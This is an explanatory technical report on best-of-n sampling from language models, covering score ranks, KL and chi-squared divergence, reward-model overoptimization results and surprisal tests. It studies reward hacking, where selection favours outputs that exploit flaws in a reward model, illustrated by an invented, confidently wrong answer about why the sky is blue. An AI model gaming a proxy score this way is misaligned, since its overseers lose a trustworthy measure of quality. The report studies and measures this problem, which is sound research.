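# Measuring how unusual best-of-n selected outputs are under the base model

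## Best-of-n selection and three meanings of "unusual"

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better outputs from a language model without retraining it. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes at that step, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Best-of-n draws n independent outputs for the same prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI also calls the method rejection sampling or reranking, and tested it on WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering system. The best of 64 answers beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to raise a score. Human judges saw a clear improvement even with the best of four.

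In this report, the base model is the model that generates the candidates, whether it is only pretrained or already fine-tuned. Many papers call it the "reference model" instead. Selection is based on the proxy score, a number that stands in for something harder to measure, such as helpfulness or accuracy. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

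In an invented example with n = 5, the base model returns five answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and a reward model scores them.

| Candidate | Proxy score |
|---|---|
| Two correct sentences: air scatters blue light more than red | 1.1 |
| A correct paragraph that also explains red sunsets | 1.9 |
| A claim that the sky reflects the ocean | −0.4 |
| A tidy bulleted answer claiming that blue light reaches us first because it travels faster through air than red | 2.6 |
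| A remark that this is a great question, and nothing else | −1.3 |

Best-of-5 keeps the fourth answer, which gets the physics wrong. The reward model scored it too high, perhaps because of its confident layout. An output that scores high because of an error in the scoring function is an exploit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-n as widely used but prone to picking exploits, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Yet the fourth answer would look much like plenty of the base model's other outputs.

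### What selection does to the score rank

Raw proxy scores have no natural unit, and best-of-n uses only their order. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that any rescaling that preserves this order leaves the winner unchanged. The useful quantity is therefore the score rank u, the fraction of the base model's outputs to the same prompt that score no higher than the output in question. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the model would write for that prompt. To estimate the rank, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) samples a pool of 960 responses per prompt, counts an output's place in the pool from the bottom, and divides by 961.

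*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives the distribution of the selected output, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. All possible outputs to one prompt can be arranged on a line from the lowest score to the highest, with each output taking up a length equal to its probability. Together they fill the interval from 0 to 1, and an output's rank is the point where its segment ends. Sampling once from the base model is equivalent to picking a random point on this line, so the rank of a base sample is uniform. For example, it has a 30% chance of falling below 0.3.

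Best-of-n drops n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. That point lies below u only if all n points do, which happens with probability u^n because the draws are independent. The density of the selected rank is the derivative of this, n·u^(n−1). For a single base sample the density is 1 everywhere, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by

n·u^(n−1).

This holds for outputs that each have a very small probability under the base model, as nearly every long text does. At n = 100, an output at the very top becomes 100 times as likely as under the base model, and one at rank 0.99 becomes about 37 times as likely. Near rank 0.955, the probability is unchanged. An output at rank 0.9, though better than about 90% of what the base model writes, keeps only about 0.3% of its original probability.

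The mean rank of the selected output is n/(n+1). This is because, if we draw one more sample from the base model, each of the n+1 outputs is equally likely to be the best, so the new one beats the selected output with probability 1/(n+1). The median rank is the value of u for which u^n = 1/2.

| n | Mean rank | Median rank | Chance that the selected output is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.841 | 4% |
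| 16 | 0.941 | 0.958 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9993 | over 99.99% |

The derivation does not depend on the outputs being text. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, apply it to image generators and show that the average output can be a poor guide to the selected one. On a set of hard prompts, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.235 with single images, against 0.180 for its base model. With the best of 128 images, it scored 0.666, against 0.685 for the base model. The training had improved the typical image but worsened the rare, very good ones that determine the result at n = 128.

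Ties in the proxy score weaken selection. Suppose the proxy is a pass/fail check and half of the base model's outputs pass. Even with a very large n, best-of-n can only return a random passing output, so no output becomes more than twice as likely as before. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also gives the exact factor with ties as (F^n − (F⁻)^n)/(F − F⁻), where F is the fraction of base outputs that score no higher than the given one and F⁻ is the fraction that score strictly lower. The factor never exceeds n, with or without ties.

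That ceiling limits how strange the winner can be. The selected output is one of the n candidates, so it can have a property only if at least one candidate has it. If a single base sample has the property with probability p, the selected output has it with probability at most

1 − (1−p)^n,

which is itself never more than n·p. Suppose a model slips into another language in one answer out of 10,000. With n = 100, the selected answer does so at most 1% of the time, and it reaches that limit only if the proxy ranks every such answer above all the others.

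### Improbable, atypical, odd

"Unusual" can mean at least three things when people say it of a model's output, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

An output can be unusual in the sense that its exact string is improbable, but this is true of nearly every text that isn't very short. If the base model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of about one third, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 10^95. Dull answers have probabilities of this order too. Selection at n = 100 raises the probability to at most about 1 in 10^93, so we still wouldn't expect to see the same string twice. A tiny probability alone is therefore not a sign that anything odd has happened.

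An output can also lie outside the range of ordinary samples on some measured property, such as its length, its number of bullet points or its average probability per token. If 95% of the base model's answers about the sky are between 40 and 250 words long, a 900-word answer is atypical in length and a 120-word answer is typical. This measure is far more informative than the bare probability of a string because it compares the output with others from the same model for the same prompt. Best-of-n selection makes the score rank extreme by construction. At n = 100, half of all selected outputs rank above 0.993. How far selection shifts any other property depends on how that property relates to the proxy. Selected outputs will tend to be long if the reward model favors long answers, but the distribution of lengths stays unchanged if length and score are independent.

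Finally, an output can strike a reader as odd. Readers judge it against what a sensible person would write, which may differ from what the base model usually produces. A purely pretrained model given a question will sometimes continue with five more questions, as though filling in a quiz sheet. This may be typical for that model, but it looks broken to someone who wanted an answer. Conversely, the 900-word answer is far outside the model's usual range, but a reader who sees only that answer, and finds it clear, has no reason to think it strange. Even a probable string can seem odd. Text that repeats one sentence fifty times can be far more probable than a normal answer of the same length, because every repetition makes the next easier to predict.

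The wrong answer about the speed of blue light was improbable as a string, but so were all the other candidates. It was an exploit even though its length and layout were typical and only a reader who knows some optics would notice the error. An exploit is conspicuous if someone without the proxy score could tell it from ordinary base-model samples, which is a separate question from whether it is bad.

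### Two ways for the proxy to fail

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection on an imperfect measure, so they apply directly to best-of-n. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the system, and adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals.

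Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the score equals true quality plus a random error, the output with the highest score is likely to have both high quality and a lucky error. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the winner's excess score divides between the two in proportion to their variances. If each has a variance of 1, the best of 100 outputs scores about 3.5 above the average. Half of that is error, but the other half, roughly 1.8, is real quality, so the winner is still much better than a random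 sample.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves outside the region where the proxy works. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learned to score length itself because longer answers were always better in its training data. Strong enough selection then picks answers so long that the extra length no longer helps, even though the score keeps rising.

The distinction affects how the winner will look. An output that wins through noise may owe its score to a quirk of the reward model that corresponds to nothing a reader could see, and it can be typical in every other respect. An output that wins by extremal Goodhart lies outside the region covered by the reward model's training data. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, that data came from the base model's own samples, so an output outside the region would be atypical for the base model too. If the reward model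 was trained on other text, even quite ordinary samples from the base model could fall outside the region.

The two are harder to tell apart from results alone. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge of true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected harder on the smaller models' scores, true quality first rose and then fell. Normally distributed noise cannot produce such a fall, and they attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart. But Gui and colleagues prove that independent noise alone can produce it if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly enough as its size grows. A top score then mostly indicates an enormous error, and as n grows the winner's expected quality falls back to that of a random sample. So a decline in quality at large n does not show that the winners have become atypical in anything except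 their scores.

The decline is also not universal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on the same benchmark with n up to 256 and found no statistically supported decline. Such failures were rare in their wider collection of real candidate pools, and all of them were in code generation. Whether accuracy falls seems to depend heavily on the reward model.

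People ask how unusual the winners are because two lines of thought lead to opposite expectations. One is that strong optimization finds extreme solutions. The article *edge instantiation* argues that the maximum of almost any goal we manage to write down will lie at a "weird extreme". In its best-known example, a machine told to produce smiles fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces, because the smallest faces allow the largest number. *Embedded Agency* (2019), in terms closer to best-of-n, argues that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart but that optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. The other line of thought appears in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which holds that language models learn in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out one of them, the assistant. If so, even a top-scoring sample should read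 like something a human-like character might write.

The smiley-face argument concerns the maximum over all possible outputs, and best-of-n selection does not come close to that. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000, where the median winner has a score that the base model reaches about once in 87,000 samples for that prompt. Such an output is rare, but the base model still wrote it without any influence from the score. The persona argument also leaves these rare outputs largely unaddressed, because it is mostly about how models ordinarily behave, and a few dozen ordinary samples provide very little evidence about what a model writes once in 87,000 tries.

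## KL divergence between selected outputs and the base model

The usual measure of how far best-of-n moves away from the base model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model writes output y for a given prompt, and q(y) the probability that best-of-n returns it. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two over selected outputs:

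KL(q‖p) = average of log(q(y)/p(y)), with y drawn from q.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means that both processes produce every output equally often.

For best-of-n, the ratio q(y)/p(y) is the factor n·u^(n−1) for an output of score rank u. Its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u, so the only thing left to find is the average of log u over selected outputs. The selected rank falls below e^(−t) with probability e^(−nt). This makes −log u an exponential random variable with mean 1/n, and the KL divergence is therefore

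log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | KL (nats) | Top share of base outputs with the same KL | KL per token of a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 53% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 25% | 0.003 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7% | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.27% | 0.012 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0045% | 0.020 |

The third column is based on a simpler procedure that OpenAI uses to explain KL divergence. If we keep sampling from the base model until an output falls in a chosen set, the KL divergence of the result is minus the log of the set's probability under the base model. Best-of-100 has the same KL divergence as a rule that accepts only the top 2.7% of the base model's outputs. Each tenfold increase in n adds at most about 2.3 nats, which is why OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

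The last column divides the KL by 500 to give a per-token figure, which works because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. At n = 100, the KL per token is 0.007 nats, so the selection process gives each token of a selected answer a probability only 0.7% higher, on geometric average, than the base model does. If the change were spread evenly, no single word would look wrong, but it could also be concentrated in a few tokens. For example, a process that always opened with the same word, one the base model picks one time in 37, and sampled the rest from the base model would also have a KL of 3.6 nats, and anyone who read a few of its answers would notice the repeated opening.

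### Why the formula is only an upper bound

OpenAI stated the formula for distributions in which no single output has positive probability. Language models don't satisfy this condition, since every text they can write has positive probability. Many papers nevertheless treated the formula as exact for language models until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

This is because, when outputs are represented as segments on a line from 0 to 1, the formula treats every point on the line as a separate output with its own factor n·u^(n−1). But all the points within a segment are the same text, which gets the average factor over that segment. Averaging the factors before taking logarithms can lower the KL divergence but cannot raise it.

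Beirami and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that has just two outputs, each with probability 1/2, and a score that prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. At n = 2 the true KL is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. At n = 10 the figures are 0.69 and 1.40. Even a process that always returned the better output would only double its probability, so the true KL can never exceed log 2, or about 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

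The formula's error depends on how likely the model is to repeat itself. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For a prompt where every possible answer has a probability below one in a billion, the error at n = 100 is less than 0.00002 nats. Individual essays and long explanations have probabilities far below that. The formula becomes a loose upper bound once n times the probability of the top-scoring output is well above 1, because the same winner then turns up repeatedly. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, a small Google model, on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?". For such prompts, where the outputs vary little, the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

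True KL can also rise in steps. In one constructed case with five outputs, the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. KL levels off near log 4, about 1.4 nats, while best-of-n keeps returning the second-best output. KL climbs again only when n approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear among the candidates.

Since nobody can list all the outputs of a real language model, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the base probability ε of the selected output:

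(1−ε)^n · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] · log([1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε).

This estimate is the exact KL divergence for a hypothetical model in which the selected output has probability ε and is the best possible one, and every other output is vanishingly improbable. The first part covers the cases where none of the n draws hits the best output, and the second covers the rest. At n = 100, an ε of one in a billion gives 3.6 nats, the same as the simple formula. An ε of 0.01 still gives 3.59, but 0.1 gives 2.30 and 0.5 gives 0.69. In practice, one averages the estimate over many runs of best-of-n. The average tracked the true value closely in their numerical tests, though single estimates can vary a lot when either a likely output or a rare one could be selected. They conjecture that the average never falls below the true KL. This held in tens of thousands of random examples, but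 they have not proved it.

The estimator assumes that no two outputs have the same score. A pass/fail check on long answers badly violates this assumption. If half of the base model's answers pass, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, as in the two-output example. But each answer has a tiny probability, so the estimator returns almost the full formula. In that case, the pass rate is the number to use. Recent theoretical work such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) treats the formula as an upper bound, but many published plots still treat it as the exact KL. Those plots are conservative, because they overstate how far best-of-n drifts from the base model.

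### The same KL for sensible and absurd proxies

The formula log n − (n−1)/n does not depend on what the proxy score measures. If there are no ties, selecting by a good reward model, a bad reward model or the average word length of the answer gives a KL of 3.6 nats at n = 100.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the score is a hash of the text, a number computed by a fixed scrambling of the characters and unrelated to meaning or style. Best-of-100 on this score has a KL of 3.6 nats, because some texts become almost 100 times as likely and most become practically impossible. But the selected outputs are ordinary in length, wording, accuracy and everything else except the hash. Without the hash function, no reader or statistical test could distinguish them from single samples.

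If 1% of the base model's outputs are garbled and a broken reward model ranks all of them above everything else, best-of-100 will return garbled text 63% of the time, and the KL divergence will again be 3.6 nats. KL divergence limits how far selection can shift any visible property, since no property can differ by more nats than the whole text does. The reward model determines how much of that divergence appears in properties a reader would notice.

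KL is also an average, over outputs and usually over prompts, so it can obscure large differences on individual outputs or prompts. This is less of a problem for best-of-n because the log ratio has an upper limit. At n = 100, the log ratio of a selected output is never above 4.6. It is above 3.9 for half of selected outputs and below 1.6 for about 5%. A retrained model has no such limit. It could behave exactly like the base model on 99 prompts and differ by 100 nats on one, and the average over prompts would be only 1 nat.

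Gao and colleagues give an example that shows how little we can infer about a particular answer from KL. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the reward model had only 12 million parameters. A single sample was a rambling passage about mussels. Best-of-10 gave the right answer, a sponge. Best-of-100, best-of-300 and best-of-1,000 all gave the same description of a tornado. At n = 3,000 the selected answer was a definition of a bore hole, and at n = 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole. The formula adds 2.3 nats between n = 100 and n = 1,000, even though the selected text is the same. KL describes the selection procedure as a whole, so a single output doesn't have a KL of its own. The answers selected at large n were fluent, encyclopedic sentences that answered the riddle badly.

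### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

KL is a convenient measure of how strongly a method has optimized the proxy, though it is a poor measure of how unusual an output is. Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking at inference time as true quality falling while the proxy score and KL continue to rise. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this pattern in 2022, using the large judge of quality and smaller imitators described earlier.

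The judge, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The base models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, were versions of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations. The researchers then optimized against each proxy using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and plotted the gold score against KL divergence.

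Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve bends down later because log d grows more slowly than d.

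"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to data already seen. But the KL values for best-of-n come from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, so they are too high for any prompt where the winning answer was likely under the base model. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the fitted constants are of little use for predicting how today's systems behave.

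Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, and it was slower both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. This is partly because best-of-n has close to the minimum KL for its mean score rank. Among all processes whose outputs have a mean score rank of 0.990, the one with the lowest KL multiplies the base probabilities by an exponential function of rank. Its KL is less than 0.0001 nats below that of best-of-100. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model changed by the previous step. Some of the resulting drift adds to the KL by changing wording or habits that the score ignores.

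For this reason Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A change unrelated to the score can raise KL without moving either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior drastically while adding very little KL. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially showed a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

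OpenAI reports that in its early work, on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Matching that figure with best-of-n takes about 60,000 samples per prompt. But OpenAI adds that "not all nats are equal", and the two methods match only in KL. A best-of-60,000 output has been selected much more strongly on the proxy than an output from a model trained to 10 nats.

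Commenters on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022), a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback, disputed how much further reinforcement learning can move from the base model than best-of-n. One of them, LawrenceC, wrote that reinforcement learning finds sentences 30 or more nats from the base distribution "all the time", whereas nobody will ever run best-of-n with e^30, or about 10 trillion, samples. The comment gives no measurements. LawrenceC also used the term cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the text is, but even a dull 200-token answer can easily have a cross-entropy of 200 nats. The comparison with best-of-n makes sense only if the 30 nats are KL divergence. In that case, the comment describes a distance from the base model that best-of-n can't practically reach, and evidence about strange text from heavily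 trained models would tell us little about best-of-n at n = 100.

LawrenceC did not conclude that best-of-n is safe, and doubted that best-of-e^30 would be. Erik Jenner, another commenter, suspected selection may seem safer partly because nobody selects hard enough to match a trained model's score. But Jenner also thought training could do damage that selection would not, and gave a toy example with two correlated quantities, a proxy X and a true quality Y.

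Let the proxy score X and the quality Y be standard normal under the base model, with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,000 samples by X has an average X of 3.2 and an average Y of 1.6, at a KL of 5.9 nats. Training could instead shift the mean of X to 3.2 and leave the mean of Y at zero, which gives the same proxy score with no improvement in quality, at a KL of 7.0 nats. Training could also raise the two means to 3.2 and 1.6, at a KL of 5.3 nats. The improvement in quality therefore depends on which change training makes.

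Buck responded to the general worry by arguing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should, in the ideal case, just reweight the base model's outputs by an exponential of their score. That gives no obvious reason to expect worse exploits than from best-of-n. The similar curves that Gao and colleagues found mildly support this view, though most of their runs had no KL penalty. When they did add one, it worked much like stopping training early.

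### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which reduces the influence of very large ratios. Suppose the base model writes a certain kind of answer once in 100 million samples, and a retrained model writes it once in 100. The probability has grown a millionfold, but the KL from this change is only 0.13 nats, less than the KL for best-of-2. The average of the ratio itself over the retrained model's outputs is about 10,000.

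In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call this average ratio the coverage coefficient, C. A low C means that the base model already produces the new process's outputs reasonably often. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, or half that in the paper's convention. For best-of-n without ties, C is n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2, so it is about 50 at n = 100.

In practice, C is useful for bounding the effect of errors in the reward model. Let ε now stand for the root-mean-square error of the proxy on ordinary base-model samples. The average error on selected outputs is then at most ε times the square root of C. With scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.15 for best-of-4 but 0.71 for best-of-100. The bound for best-of-100 guarantees almost nothing because it covers the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.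 Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist and that best-of-n can get steadily worse in them as n grows.

A variant of best-of-n that penalizes chi-squared divergence was tested on GSM8K with up to 8,192 samples per problem. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the variant raised it by 0.9%. The penalty made little difference with the largest reward model tested, where best-of-n gained 13.1% and the variant gained 12.4%.

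A KL penalty is more common than a chi-squared penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that it protects less well against reward hacking. A KL penalty lets an output's probability grow exponentially with its score, while a chi-squared penalty allows at most linear growth. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also argues that KL penalties can be too weak to prevent reward hacking, and it measures distortion with chi-squared divergence.

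Sriraman and Block find the choice of chi-squared somewhat arbitrary, since it follows from measuring reward error by squares. They propose the E_M-divergence instead, which adds up the amounts by which outputs' new probabilities exceed M times their probabilities under the base model. For best-of-100 this is about 0.15 at M = 50 and zero when M is 100 or more. They judge methods by how often their outputs beat a comparison model's, and show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal by this measure. To stop performance from declining at large n, they pick at random from the top 1/M of the candidates. With 1,000 samples and M = 10, for example, the method returns one of the best 100. Drawing more samples makes the cutoff more precise while keeping the selected fraction at 1/M.

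In all of these methods, the change in an output's probability depends only on its proxy score. Two answers with the same score receive the same proportional boost, even if one is a million times less probable than the other under the base model. The penalties limit how strongly a high score counts, but they don't screen out strange text, so the common description of them as guarding against outputs that are unlikely under the base model is easy to misread.

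Chi-squared divergence doesn't help to tell whether best-of-n winners look unusual either. Without ties, C, KL and the E_M-divergence are each the same for every proxy. The newer measures are useful mainly for trained models, where a few outputs may have become far more likely.

### Soft best-of-n

Plain best-of-n has only one setting, n, which controls both how much computation is used and how strong the selection is. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second, a temperature λ. The method draws n outputs, then chooses one at random with probabilities proportional to e^(score/λ). As λ approaches zero, the method becomes plain best-of-n. As λ grows very large, the choice becomes uniformly random, which is equivalent to drawing a single sample from the base model.

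Given the five answers about the blue sky, plain best-of-5 always returns the tidy but wrong one. With λ = 1, soft best-of-5 returns it 56% of the time and the good paragraph about red sunsets 28% of the time. With λ = 0.2, it returns the wrong answer 97% of the time. Softer selection lowers the KL but also lowers the proxy score somewhat, and it is less sensitive to small differences between scores.

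For a fixed λ, as n grows, the distribution of soft best-of-n outputs approaches the base model's probabilities multiplied by e^(score/λ) and rescaled to sum to 1. No other distribution reaches the same average score with a lower KL divergence from the base model. The KL divergence between the soft best-of-n distribution and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In a small example with three outputs, plain best-of-n needed n of about 50 to come close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence, while soft best-of-n could get near it at every n with a suitable λ.

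There is no simple formula for the KL between soft best-of-n and the base model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound that depends on n, λ and the range of the scores. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, found a tighter one that anyone can compute from the candidates' scores. For each set of candidates, take the selection probabilities w₁, …, wₙ and compute

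log n + Σ wᵢ·log wᵢ.

For the blue-sky answers at λ = 1, this comes to 0.52 nats. The average over many sets of candidates is never below the true KL, and it exceeds the large-n limit by less than log 2. In tests, 16 sets were enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 gave a value very close to the true average. The method is less useful for plain best-of-n, where one candidate has all the weight and the result is log n.

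Unlike in plain best-of-n, the KL in soft best-of-n depends on the proxy even when there are no ties. Phan and colleagues showed this with a model that had eight possible outputs. They kept the range of the scores fixed and changed only which outputs received the high ones. KL was small when the high scores went to common outputs and much larger when they went to rare ones.

For a proxy score that is either 0 or 1, with λ = 0.2 and a very large n, the KL is 0.65 nats if half of the base model's outputs score 1, and 2.1 nats if only 1% do. The KL therefore depends on how rare high scores are, but not on what the high-scoring outputs look like. It would be 2.1 nats whether that 1% were the model's clearest explanations or its garbled ones.

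## The probability the base model gives a selected output

Clear explanations and garbled text can add the same amount to the KL divergence, but the base model usually gives them very different probabilities. Surprisal measures this difference directly. It is minus the logarithm of an output's probability under the base model, so an improbable output has a high surprisal.

We compute an output's surprisal by running the base model over the prompt and the output, then adding up minus the logarithm of each output token's probability given everything before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For example, if an output's four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 0.11 and 2.30 nats, which add up to 4.49. The average is 1.12 and the perplexity is 3.07, about the same as if the model had given each token a probability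 of one third.

### Length, temperature and the scoring model

Every token adds surprisal, so longer outputs nearly always have more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, sampled 128 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On three sets of prompts, the correlation between an answer's length and its probability was between −0.85 and −0.92. If these correlations hold for log probabilities, length accounts for 73% to 85% of the variation in surprisal.

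Perplexity removes most of this effect by averaging over tokens, but averaging also makes rare events harder to detect in long answers. A single word with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to an answer's negative log-probability. That doubles the perplexity of a 20-token answer but raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only 1.4%.

Sampling settings also affect how probable an output is under the base model. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so temperatures below 1 favor the more likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. Under the original probabilities, tokens sampled at temperature 1 have an average surprisal of 0.90 nats, while those sampled at 0.6 average 0.74. Over 200 such tokens, the difference adds up to 32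 nats. A selected output sampled at 0.6 would therefore look unusually probable next to samples drawn at temperature 1, even if selection had no effect. Top-p sampling has a similar effect because it samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p.

Scoring an output with a model other than the one that generated it can also distort the result, because it measures the output's probability under the wrong model. A purely pretrained model may give a polite chatbot answer a low probability even though the fine-tuned model that wrote it produces such answers routinely. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, and leaving out part of the original prompt can inflate them.

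*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) reports the surprisal of 128 answers to a question about actors who started out on Broadway. It ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats, with a mean of 1,854 and a standard deviation of 1,039. If the answers were 256 tokens long, the cap Ichihara and colleagues used with the same model, the mean would be over 7 nats per token, a perplexity above 1,000. That is implausibly high for a model's own samples, so unless the answers were much longer, the sampling and scoring set-ups may not have matched.

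### Typical outputs are not the most probable ones

Even the most probable output can be unusual, so a high probability doesn't show that an output is typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence has a surprisal of 10.5 nats and occurs about once in 38,000 attempts. Most sequences contain around ten tails. Across all sequences, surprisal averages 32.5 nats with a standard deviation of 6.6, so the all-heads sequence is more than three standard deviations below the mean.

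In information theory, the typical set contains the sequences whose average surprisal per symbol is close to the source's entropy, which is its expected surprisal per symbol. A long sequence sampled from a stable source almost always falls in this set. Each typical sequence is less probable than the single most probable sequence, such as all heads for a coin biased toward heads, but there are so many typical sequences that together they account for nearly all of the probability.

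Similarly, a language model's most probable texts are often bad. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58, a surprisal of 58 nats, and then fell. They call this the likelihood trap. In the paper's examples, a continuation of a football report with a surprisal of 74 nats read normally, while another with only 14 nats repeated the prompt. A continuation of a different prompt, with a surprisal of 229 nats, was gibberish. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples had a surprisal below the turning point, so ordinary sampling rarely produces texts in that range.

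The researchers also built a sampler that discarded all texts past the turning point and favored the more probable of the rest. It still performed poorly compared with standard methods that adjust probabilities one token at a time.

Newer models have the same problem. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled from a sharpened version of Qwen3-4B-Base that raised each response's probability to the fourth power. On competition mathematics problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

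### Ranking surprisal among fresh samples

A better test compares an output's surprisal with that of other outputs from the same model. For example, one can draw 199 fresh samples for the same prompt with the same settings, score them all with the base model, and count how many are at least as surprising as the selected output. If 30 are, the output's upper-tail fraction is (30 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 15.5%. Adding 1 to each count includes the selected output itself. For an ordinary base sample, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so values near either end are suspicious. A value near 1 means the output is unusually probable, as repetitive text often is.

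Fresh samples are better than the rejected candidates, particularly when n is small. At n = 2, every rejected candidate is the lower-scoring member of its pair, so the rejected candidates are a biased sample of what the model writes.

The test is much stronger with many outputs than with one. About 5% of ordinary samples have a fraction below 0.05, so one such result is weak evidence. But if selection raises surprisal by one standard deviation on average, 100 prompts are enough to detect this clearly, because the standard error of the mean is only about 0.1 standard deviations.

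An answer twice as long as usual will rank high on total surprisal even if its wording is ordinary. Comparing it only with fresh samples of similar length shows whether the wording is improbable for an answer that long. A study should report this comparison alongside the one with samples of all lengths, because they measure different things.

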